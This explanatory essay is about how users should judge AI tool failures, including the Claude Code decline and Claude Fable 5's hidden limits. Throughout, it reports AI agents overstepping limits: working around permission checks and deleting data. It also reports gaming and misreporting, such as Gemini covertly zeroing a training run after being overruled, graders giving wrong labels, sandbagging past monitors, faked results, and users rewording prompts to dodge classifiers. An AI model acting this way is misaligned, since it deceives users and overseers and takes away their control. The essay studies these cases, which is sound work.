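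A failure may also reduce trust in people other than the one who made the error. In a follow-up study, when one doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, trust fell in that doctor and, by a smaller amount, in doctors generally. A user who blames an AI tool's failure on one model's lack of ability can switch to another model from the same company, but if she thinks the company deceived her, she has reason to doubt all its models and its announcements about them.

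### What goes wrong in Claude Code sessions

Real failures are harder to classify as failures of ability or integrity. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, according to Anthropic (2026). An agent that deletes files without asking may have misunderstood its instructions, which is an ability failure, or gone beyond limits it had correctly identified, which is closer to an integrity failure. The files are missing either way, so the user can't tell from the result alone which kind of failure occurred.

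Such actions are a common reason why sessions go badly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic analyzed about 40,000 Claude Code sessions per model with Clio, an automated tool that produces overall statistics without exposing individual conversations. About 1.4% of the new model's sessions had a negative tone. The most common causes were:

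| Cause | Share of negative sessions |
|---|---|
| Acting without the user's permission | 34.7% |
| Technical problems that kept recurring | 18.3% |
| Poor-quality work | 15.8% |
| Mistakes and untrue claims stated with confidence | 11.6% |
| Overlong explanations, which users criticised | 11.2% |

Clio graded the tone of Claude's messages, not the mood of the users. The figures still give some indication of what upset users, because Claude's tone often turned negative after a user complained. On claude.ai, the company's chat service, users' criticism after a failed answer was the most common cause, accounting for 28.8% of negative conversations.

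Recurring technical problems and poor-quality work, which are plainly ability failures, make up 34.1% of the negative Claude Code sessions, almost exactly the same share as acting without permission. If users see unauthorised actions as a breach of their agreement with the tool, integrity failures cause trouble at least as often as poor work does.

These percentages show how often each cause occurred, not how much trust users lost because of it. Acting without permission was three times as common as confident errors and false claims. If a false claim reduces trust three times as much as an unauthorised action, the two did equal damage overall; at ten times as much, false claims did far more. Nobody measured the users' trust before and after these sessions.

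The causes are also mostly failures that users noticed. A user may soon see that an agent has changed a file she told it to leave alone, but if she believes a false claim, she doesn't object to it and the session ends in a friendly tone. The table therefore probably understates false claims more than unauthorised actions. Only about one session in 200 turned negative because of an unauthorised action, so most users would rarely meet one.

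In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a negative tone in only 0.7% of about 20,000 Claude Code sessions, all because of task failure. This does not show that unauthorised actions have stopped, because Anthropic counts breaking agreed rules as task failure in its analysis of claude.ai and may have done the same here. The share of Claude Code sessions with a positive tone also fell, from 22.6% to 6.6%, so the grading may simply have shifted towards neutral.

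### How users misjudge intent

Under the third view, users should ask whether an accident could explain a failure, but people are often bad at judging this. *Correspondence Bias*, a review of research on how people explain behaviour, describes a tendency to favour character over circumstances as an explanation. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, readers of a political essay thought the writer believed its argument, even when they knew that someone else had chosen the writer's side. Other researchers have studied the same tendency in judgements of ability, emotion and morality.

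With an AI tool, the circumstances include unclear requests, missing files, overloaded servers and sessions so long that early instructions get lost. A user who overlooks them underestimates how often honest tools do suspicious things. If she believes that an honest tool would delete the log by accident in one case in 1,000, when the real figure is one in 20, then even with sound reasoning she will be 83% sure that the tool is holding back when she should be 9% sure.

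She cannot easily correct the figure from her own experience, because she may see only one such incident a year. The company that runs the tool sees many more, but it has an interest in calling them accidents. Stories from other users can also mislead her. If an honest tool does something suspicious in one session in 1,000, a million sessions a day will produce 1,000 such incidents. If one in 100 of the affected users posts about it, she can read ten new stories every day. Without knowing how many sessions went normally, she can learn little from these stories about the tool's honesty.

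Some suspicious acts are deliberate but not disloyal. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In even rarer cases, the model started other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a separate goal.

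A user who discovered one of these workarounds could reasonably conclude that the model was working against her. She would be wrong about its aim, but right to trust it less with permissions. The two-type example is too simple for such cases because it leaves out tools that break rules in order to help. She should count these over-eager tools as honest when she estimates how often an honest tool would do something suspicious. This raises the estimated accident rate and lowers her suspicion of sabotage, but she still needs to limit what the agent can do.

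Users can also mistake sabotage for an accident. A tool that was holding back effectively would make mistakes that honest tools often make, such as treating start-up shocks as sensor faults, rather than delete its logs. If honest tools make that mistake in 5% of jobs and the tool that is holding back makes it in 6%, one instance raises the engineer's suspicion only from 1% to 1.2%. Careful reasoning protects her much better from clumsy deception than from skilful deception. Because such a mistake reveals so little, her conclusion depends almost entirely on her initial suspicion, and to set that sensibly she needs some idea of how often AI models secretly work against their users.

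## How often AI models have secretly worked against their users

The pump engineer's program could have discarded the start-up shocks for at least four reasons. The model may have sabotaged the job. Its developer may have limited it on some requests, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. An outsider may have tampered with the model or with the software it ran. Or the model may have picked a bad filter and then claimed to have verified the analysis, which is an ordinary fault that looks deliberate once she discovers it.

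She can seldom identify the cause from the output, because all four could produce the same line of code and the same estimate of 22 years. Running the job again would show whether the model usually picks that filter, but any of the four could explain why it does. She lacks most of the evidence that would distinguish them. Only the developer knows what limits it has set, and she would look for tampering only if she already suspected it. The model's written reasoning may reveal an aim, but it does not always reflect what produced the answer, and some tools show only a summary. She therefore has to judge largely by how common each cause is.

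### Malware that changed engineering results

The clearest known case of an outsider secretly corrupting technical work is older than language models. SentinelLABS's security report *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that altered engineering and physics programs as they ran, adding small, systematic errors to their calculations. The programs that best matched its targets included LS-DYNA, used to simulate crashes, and PKPM, used to analyze structures.

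The malware spread through a site's network, apparently so that an engineer who distrusted a result and repeated the calculation on another computer would get the same wrong answer. Asking an AI model to check its own work in a new session has a similar problem, because whatever made the first answer wrong may also affect the check.

Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says that the malware was almost certainly made by a state, probably the United States, and was used against Iran. VPNCentral's *Fast16 malware manipulated nuclear weapons simulation data to sabotage test results* reports that a later analysis by Symantec and Carbon Black concluded that it targeted simulations for nuclear weapons research. Few engineers do work that a government would put this much effort into sabotaging.

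The malware also shows that well-made sabotage can stay hidden for years. Somebody uploaded a copy nearly ten years ago to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, and only one of those programs flagged it at the time of the SentinelLABS report. If the operation spoiled any research, the researchers probably blamed their own models or materials. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such sabotage is rare.

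### A training run full of zeros

Researchers can test more directly for sabotage by an AI model itself, because they can put the model in a simulated workplace and read everything it does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for such failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic. They wrote scenarios in which a second AI system played the model's colleagues and imitated the computer systems around it.

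In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team wanted to remove certain internal representations, including some linked to introspection, from another AI model during training. In the simulated records, Gemini had objected twice, and the project lead had overruled it and restricted where it could post. Before the run began, Gemini zeroed out the numbers that defined what to remove.

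The training ran for three hours and finished normally but removed nothing. Gemini reported success without mentioning the zeros. It disclosed them only after the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the summary omitted any changes.

A colleague who found the zeros without seeing Gemini's reasoning could easily have taken them for a placeholder somebody forgot to replace. An accident is very unlikely, though, because Gemini wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the run openly would alert the team.

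Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Another model, GPT-5.5, sorted the runs by whether the agent had interfered without permission and whether it had told the team. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Runs with covert sabotage | Runs with disclosed interference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
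| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Kimi acted covertly once, when it made an unauthorised backup. The six models not shown committed no covert sabotage either. Many models overrode their instructions, but nearly all of them disclosed it, so the team could see the problem.

Twenty runs give only rough rates. Gemini's true rate of covert sabotage in this scenario could be from about 34% to 74%, and a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. The researchers had also refined the scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's 55% is therefore the rate for one scenario developed to provoke misbehaviour, and another scenario might have provoked a different model.

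Gemini may also have been reacting to the test itself. In 12 of its 20 runs, it wrote that the situation might be an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These rates are similar, but 20 runs are too few to show whether suspecting a test changed its behavior.

### Wrong labels from Claude models

Google's model behaves worst in the study, which may concern readers because Anthropic competes with Google. The same study also found a different kind of covert bad work, mainly in Anthropic's own models. AI companies often use one model to grade another's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues gave such graders 18 transcripts in which an AI agent had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether the agent had complied. The right answer was always no.

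The researchers then varied what they told the grader about how its employer would use the answers. When told that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered "yes" 85.6% of the time. When told instead that a "yes" would count against the behaviour, its error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same each time, so the stated consequences must have changed the answers.

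Clearer instructions helped a lot. With a strict definition of compliance, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label only 6.7% of the time. In most other cases it gave no valid label, usually because it refused to, which is at least an error that users can see.

Four models from other companies had error rates of 1% to 14% under the original instructions. But the researchers had chosen cases about mass surveillance and AI welfare, which Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other companies' models might do worse on topics that their own training emphasises.

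### Tests that found no unprompted sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for sabotage in a wider range of research tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks that included preparing training data and summarising experiments. Some of the tasks would change the model's own behaviour or help to replace it.

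The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but they reviewed a subset of these by hand and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research that the models described as inappropriate or concerning.

UK AISI later repeated the exercise with 297 scenarios, testing Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Its paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, again reports no unprompted sabotage. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. If a model runs 297 scenarios once each without sabotage, its true sabotage rate in such scenarios is probably below 1%.

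In a second test, the institute gave each model a task history in which sabotage had already begun, and checked whether the model would correct it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model presented its work as harmless while its reasoning showed otherwise. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this in 5–8% of such cases.

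Ordinary users will rarely hand a model half-finished sabotage, but the result matters when several agents work on one project and each continues from the last one's files. It also suggests newer models may conceal more when they misbehave. The news site Forkast reports that when UK AISI ran this kind of test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it in 76% of the cases where it continued the sabotage.

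The clean results should reassure users only to the extent that a model that sabotages real work would also do so in a test. All four models in the later study could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when the researchers asked them to. Souly and colleagues add that a model might hold back from sabotage unless it was confident of not being caught. For a user who initially sees a 1% chance that a model sabotages work, a clean result lowers that estimate to 0.5% if the tests would expose half of all models that do, but only to 0.9% if they would expose a tenth.

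Tests that find no misbehavior may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI reports that when its testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Because the testers prompted this behavior, the result doesn't measure how often Astra would do it unasked.

### Cheating to look successful

Gemini's sabotage and Claude's wrong labels both arose in conflicts over how to train AI models. The pump engineer's work involves no such conflict, but a model could still look successful without doing the job. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns in training to game a test instead of completing the task, for example by changing a failing test so that it passes.

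Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking, such as faking test results, can lead to worse behaviour, including sabotage of safety research code.

Cheating is common enough that evaluators run into it without looking for it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It mentions more than 100 solutions in METR's capability tests that METR judged to be cheating. The list itself contains 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived somebody, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

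None of the agents successfully erased the evidence from their logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case. The pump engineer reads the plot and the summary, not the log, so she would have missed at least some of them.

METR's list is a collection of known cases, so it cannot show how often they happen. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, where it picked the most interesting ones, and 21 came from Anthropic's published system cards. A company that publishes little would hardly appear on the list, however badly its models behaved.

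### Less secure code for some customers

A model can also do worse work for some users than for others. The American security company CrowdStrike tested this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), using DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese developer. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase about the customer that was irrelevant to the task, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, for a total of 30,250 requests.

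DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt mentioned no customer. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. In one example, the model wrote code with severe flaws for a Tibetan financial institution and claimed that the code followed PayPal's best practices. The model wrote a secure version when the prompt didn't mention the institution.

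The 27.2% comes from only 250 answers, and among 121 combinations a few should score that badly by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several sensitive phrases, including mentions of Uyghurs and the spiritual movement Falun Gong, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. An AI model graded the code, and in a sample of 85 answers that a person also scored, it correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

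CrowdStrike could not establish the cause. DeepSeek could have trained the model to write bad code for these customers, but CrowdStrike considers this unlikely. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the political line that Chinese law requires, and that this training unintentionally taught the model to associate certain names with bad qualities, which weakened its code.

A customer in Tibet is unlikely to discover any of this. Serious flaws appear in 27.2% of the code she receives and 19% of everyone else's, so she can infer almost nothing from a single flaw. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, she would need to compare about 400 answers that mention Tibet with 400 that do not. By contrast, users would easily notice the model's refusals to write code for Falun Gong, which occurred in 45% of cases.

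### Counting the cases that users post

The largest collection of cases from real use comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for screenshots and shared conversations in which an AI tool seemed to pursue its own aim or hide what it was doing. They found 698 separate incidents in 3.4 million posts from between October 2025 and March 2026.

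Several of these cases would concern people who use AI for technical work. One tool invented test results for a trading strategy, including profits and dates, and later said it had done so "to sound authoritative". A coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard fault, then faked data to make the repair look real. When a user asked an agent built on the Kimi model to start Claude Opus, the agent failed to do so and posed as Opus for seven hours.

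In all three cases, the evidence includes the tool's own confession. The test results were invented whatever the reason, but the confession does not show which of the four causes was responsible, because a model that invents results can also invent a reason for doing so.

The 698 incidents also include many that involved no secrecy, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted behaviour "related" to scheming, such as openly ignoring an instruction to stop. They had Claude Opus 4.6 score each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and counted posts that scored at least 5. In a trial on 52 posts, its scores agreed with those of two human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

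| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 (clear evidence, but partial, minor or of uncertain credibility) | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 (unambiguous and serious) | 0 |

Nearly three quarters of the incidents had the lowest qualifying score. The researchers say a failure to understand instructions may explain some of the most damaging incidents better than a hidden aim does. In one of these, Claude Code deleted a system that held two and a half years of student submissions.

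Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the five months, from 65 to 319, while posts on the subject rose only 1.7-fold. Developers released several new agents in that time. Models may have become more likely to misbehave, but more people may also have used agents for longer tasks, or learned to post better evidence when something went wrong. The data are not enough to separate these explanations.

Public posts cannot give a rate either. Suppose people ran 100 million sessions with AI agents in those five months. If users posted about one incident in 100, the 698 posts would mean that such incidents occurred in 0.07% of sessions. If they posted about one in 10,000, the share would be 7%. The search also covered only one website, many professionals may not publish their work, and users cannot report deception they did not notice.

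AI companies see more of their models' behavior than users do. According to Forkast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol includes an incident in which the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not been. OpenAI also reports in the system card that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users intend in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Scientific American points out that an agent can do damage without any agenda of its own. If the pump engineer tells an agent to deliver a verified analysis by noon and it cannot verify the analysis, it might falsely claim that it did in order to meet her request.

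### Where suspicion should start

None of these figures measures how often models sabotage ordinary engineering work, but together they narrow down how suspicious a user should be at the start. In the scenario with the zeros, two of the 12 models acted covertly at least once. The 1% suspicion in the earlier two-type example is therefore probably too low as an estimate of the chance that a tool would ever hold back. It is probably too high as an estimate of the chance that a tool will deliberately spoil one routine job, since UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage even in tasks that gave the models a possible motive.

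Users have more reason to suspect secret sabotage in some jobs than in others. Work that would change an AI model gives the model a possible motive, and political topics may set off side effects of its training. A weapons laboratory has to consider interference by foreign states, and a model's developer may want to limit work it considers dangerous. Work on a pump bracket raises none of these concerns, but the engineer should still expect false claims of finished work, which Yang and colleagues found in more than a third of agents' reports.

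Suppose she thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the agent will sabotage her analysis and a 2% chance of an ordinary silent error. If she then finds a silent error, the chance that it was deliberate is about 5%, so she should first look for a bad filter or a misunderstood request. On a project like the one in Gemini's scenario, the chance of sabotage might be 20%, and the same error would be about 90% likely to be deliberate.

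## Two hidden declines in Claude in 2026

Two of the four possible explanations for the pump engineer's bad filter were an ordinary fault and a deliberate limit set by the developer, and Claude's users encountered both within a few months. In the spring of 2026, Claude Code did worse work for several weeks, mostly because of mistakes that Anthropic was slow to find. In June, the company released Claude Fable 5 with limits that deliberately weakened some answers without any sign to the user.

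The three views of trust predict different reactions:

| View | After an accidental decline | After a deliberate decline |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is lost faster than it is gained | A quick, large loss once users find out, and a slow recovery | Much the same, if the damage is the same |
| Trust outlasts failures | A small loss, and most users stay | A small loss, except among people who already distrusted the company |
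| The loss depends on what the failure reveals | Less trust in the company's ability, which returns after a fix | A larger loss that extends to the company's other products and statements, and that a fix does not end |

The two cases differ in scale as well as intent. The problems in Claude Code affected a large share of its users over seven weeks. The limits in Fable 5 were meant to affect a tiny share of requests, and Anthropic stopped hiding them within days. If the amount of damage determined how much trust people lost, they should have lost far more over Claude Code.

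### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code lets users set how much effort the model spends on a task. At higher effort, the model reasons more in writing before it acts, which usually improves the result but takes longer and uses more of the user's quota. When Anthropic brought Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in the company's own tests was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent.

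In its April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic blamed the decline on three changes, of which this was the earliest.

| Change | In force | What Anthropic intended |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | To give up a little quality for speed |
| Older reasoning deleted from sessions left idle | March 26 to April 10 | To delete it once, but a bug deleted it at every turn |
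| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | To shorten answers without making the work worse |

The bug caused the most confusing damage. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the session record, so the model has the reasons for its earlier actions at each step. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning just once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, to make resuming the session cheaper. Instead, the program kept deleting all but the latest block of reasoning for the rest of the session.

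Suppose the pump engineer's agent works out that the highest readings are start-up shocks, and that the filter must keep them. She leaves for an hour and a half, then comes back and asks it to tidy up the code. The agent still has the code but not its reasons for writing it that way, so it may well remove the shocks as bad data. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Some also found that their quotas ran out faster than before, and Anthropic believes the same bug caused this.

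The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and, unless the task needed more detail, at most 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm, but one test in a broader set the company ran later showed a 3% drop. No single user could have measured a drop that small. If that meant succeeding at 77% of tasks instead of 80%, a user would need to compare about 2,900 tasks from before the change with 2,900 from the four days it was in force to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

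Anthropic had trouble finding the faults too. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the company's own daily use of the product. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. Because each change affected different users at different times, the result looked like a general, patchy decline. None of the three changes reached the API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to Claude, so businesses that used the same model through it did not have these problems.

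Only part of this was strictly hidden degradation. Anthropic announced the lower effort setting in a dialog inside the program, but not everyone affected noticed the change right away. One user replied to the head of Claude Code that he had noticed the new default only when the quality of his output "nosedived", and that fixing the problems took him about a day.

### A customer's audit and the company's first replies

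The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she analyzed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions, which included nearly 235,000 tool calls and nearly 18,000 blocks of reasoning. Her team automatically checked for cases where Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. The check found none until early March, then about ten a day. She concluded that Claude could not be trusted with complex engineering, and wrote that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences.

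Few users could have done this. She had logs from thousands of sessions and a measure that did not depend on anyone's memory of how good Claude used to be. But the audit covered only one team's work, and a change in that work could have affected the count.

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, answered Laurenzo in detail and posted the reply on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. She had written that the depth of Claude's reasoning fell by about 67% by late February. Cherny said that Claude Code had stopped displaying the reasoning, so an analysis of saved sessions might find less of it than there was. He also said that two changes had affected the reasoning itself. The model had set its own thinking time since February 9, and the default effort level had dropped in early March. He called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users and explained how to raise the level.

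Everything he said may have been true, but he did not mention the bug that deleted reasoning, and he presented the rest as choices made for users' benefit. A user who had already set effort to high and still had bad sessions would have concluded that she was probably at fault. The postmortem did not fully settle the matter either, because Laurenzo dated the decline to February and the earliest change on Anthropic's list came in March.

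By mid-April, many users suspected that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude, or secretly weakened it, to save computing power for its next model. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported that the company denied any link between the effort setting and a shortage of computing power. It also offered a more innocent theory, that people had grown used to Claude and now noticed flaws they once overlooked. This happens, which is one reason a company cannot treat every wave of complaints as proof of a fault. Anthropic had faced the same difficulty in August 2025. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced another decline to infrastructure bugs and said the first complaints had been hard to tell from normal variation in feedback.

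If the suspicion about computing power were true, the failure would be one of integrity rather than ability. A lower default effort setting does save computing power, whatever the motive, and Anthropic admitted that demand had stretched its infrastructure, so that change fits both explanations. The bug is unlikely to have been a secret attempt to save computing power, because it increased the work Anthropic's computers had to do. It changed the record at every turn, which stopped the system from reusing stored work and forced it to process more text from scratch.

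### What users made of the postmortem

Willison (2026) pointed out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the postmortem showed many of the complaints were justified. Anthropic also reset all subscribers' quotas. Rajesh Jethwa, a software consultant quoted by LeadDev, called publishing the postmortem constructive but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

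Many of the angriest reactions were about those seven weeks. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes users who felt the company had "gaslit" them by making them doubt a real problem. One of them, Muratcan Koylan, said he was led to question the quality of his own work. Another appreciated the postmortem but wrote, "I don't trust that all issues have been resolved". Some said they had already cancelled.

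This complaint differs from the one about forgetful sessions, which Anthropic answered by fixing its engineers' mistakes. The company had also told people for weeks that things were mostly fine. Whether or not it believed this, users learned that its reassurances were little help in judging whether the product worked. That gave them a reason to doubt later reassurances, including the one in the postmortem.

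It is unclear how much worse the work got. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, counting defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. That is far more than the 3% in Anthropic's test, but that test covered only one of the three changes and measured something different. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, a code security company, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. Two older Claude models did so in 51% and 50%, so these tests do not show a decline in the spring. OpenAI's models introduced vulnerabilities in around 30% of tasks.

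### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic wrote in its April postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Seven weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, with a 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the card's original version about requests for help developing frontier LLMs, the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were building the systems that supply training data, building the infrastructure that spreads training over many computers, and designing chips for machine learning.

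Fable 5 had visible safeguards for requests about cybersecurity or biology. If an automatic classifier detected a risky topic, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. But Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on AI development "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic said it could do this by altering the request before it reached the model, adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour (a steering vector), or retraining a small part of the model for these cases (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

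The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, which anyone can download and modify, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies.

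Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, criticized the policy's reasoning rather than its secrecy. He argued that the policy did not fit its stated purpose of slowing down AI that improves itself. To do that, he said, the laboratory with the best model should let everybody else use it but agree not to use it for its own frontier research. The frontier would then stop advancing, because the leading laboratory would have given up its advantage. Anthropic had done the opposite, so he expected the frontier to advance and Anthropic's lead to grow. Howard did not want to slow AI down himself.

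One answer to Howard comes from Anthropic's own reasoning. The company wrote that it worried about speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. If Anthropic's safeguards are better, it makes sense to hold back other developers and not itself. But competitors have most reason to dispute the assumption that its safeguards are better.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. It announced this on an X account it had set up around the time of the April postmortem to explain its product decisions. On June 11 it revised the system card to match. The chat applications now show users which model answered. For a flagged request, the API by default returns a refusal with the reason, but developers can choose to have another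 model answer automatically.

The fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 gives users a weaker model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 solved 80% of the real programming problems in the SWE-bench Pro test, while Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. But a user who sees the notice knows which model did the work, and can check the answer more carefully or take the job elsewhere.

### Why 0.03% did not reassure people

Averaged over all of Anthropic's customers, 0.03% is three requests in 10,000. But the company had said that these requests would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations made up 0.1% of the customers and sent 0.1% of the traffic, the limits would hit

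0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30% of their requests.

This assumes that each affected organisation sent an average amount of traffic, but AI companies may well use Claude more than most customers do. If the affected organisations sent 1% of all traffic, the limits would apply to 3% of their requests. Even 3% is higher than the rate at which many tools make silent errors in routine work.

Suppose a researcher at an affected organisation asks for a program to spread training over many computers, and the program is slow. If the limits affect 30% of requests like hers, and weakened answers fail 20% of the time while ordinary ones fail 5% of the time, the chance that Anthropic weakened this answer is about 63%. For the pump engineer, if the classifier mistakes one request like hers in 100,000 for AI development, the chance that a failed answer was weakened is about 0.004%, so she should still look for a bad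 filter.

So the same policy could barely affect most users and ruin the tool for a few. Anthropic gave examples of the work it meant to limit but not the exact boundary, so people who study how models work or train small ones for medicine could not tell whether they were among the few. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, wrote sarcastically about a model that would become "a bit dumb" at the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said it was aiming at frontier language models, which are far from Alzheimer's research, but a researcher who got a disappointing answer had only the company's word for that.

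The 0.03% figure also came from Anthropic alone, and users couldn't check it because of the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi noticed many people on social media confidently claiming that the real rate must be much higher. They had no good evidence for this, but they also couldn't find any that would have corrected them.

### The case for hiding the limits

Anthropic had better reasons than its critics usually acknowledged. A notice that appears whenever a classifier detects a forbidden topic also helps people evade the classifier. Someone who wants help with a rival model can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. Two users told thezvi's readers, perhaps jokingly, that they avoided triggering the classifiers by leaving out words such as "improve" or "adversaries". A laboratory determined to evade the limits could automate the rewording and test thousands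 of variants.

A developer with a visible safeguard therefore has to make it cover a wider range of requests, so that rewording does not help, and it then catches harmless ones too. Fable 5's other safeguards affected even ordinary programming tasks. When Anthropic tested the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of such tasks, 20.9% of attempts triggered a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 took over the rest of the task. The model scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, which is the same model without those safeguards. The rate was lower in everyday use, where Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

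If the limits are hidden, someone trying to evade them cannot easily tell whether a poor answer comes from a limit or bad luck, so a narrow classifier may be enough. Anthropic gave this as its reason for hiding them, saying it could target the limits more precisely, raise very few false alarms and release the model sooner. When it made the limits visible, it warned users to expect more false alarms, at least for a time. Judged only by the answers people received, the hidden version may have harmed fewer users.

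Anthropic announced the policy itself on the day of release, including the purpose of the limits, the methods and the estimated share of traffic affected. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. In the two-type example, a company that wanted to cheat its customers would have little reason to publish any of this, so the disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour.

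People who disliked the terms could also stay with Opus 4.8, which they had been using until the day before. thezvi adds that every AI company holds its models back in ways users cannot see, for example by training them to avoid sexual or violent material, and that the company may not know everything its training has suppressed.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks. When a model steers a story away from violence, readers can usually judge the result for themselves, but a program for training a language model may run for days before anyone learns that it was badly designed. A hidden limit is more like a silent error when the work is more technical.

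### The case against

thezvi sympathized with Anthropic's motives but thought the choice was a serious mistake, because a hidden limit also disrupts the work of everyone who fears it. He would accept ten times as many interventions if users could see each one. An invented example shows how that could do less harm. Out of a million requests, hidden limits weaken 300, but users worry about 3% of the million and spend ten minutes rechecking each of those 30,000, or 5,000 hours in all. Visible limits intervene in 3,000 requests, and if each intervention takes up half an hour, the total is 1,500 hours. If users worried about only 0.3% of requests, they would spend 500 hours rechecking, and the hidden limits would do less harm.

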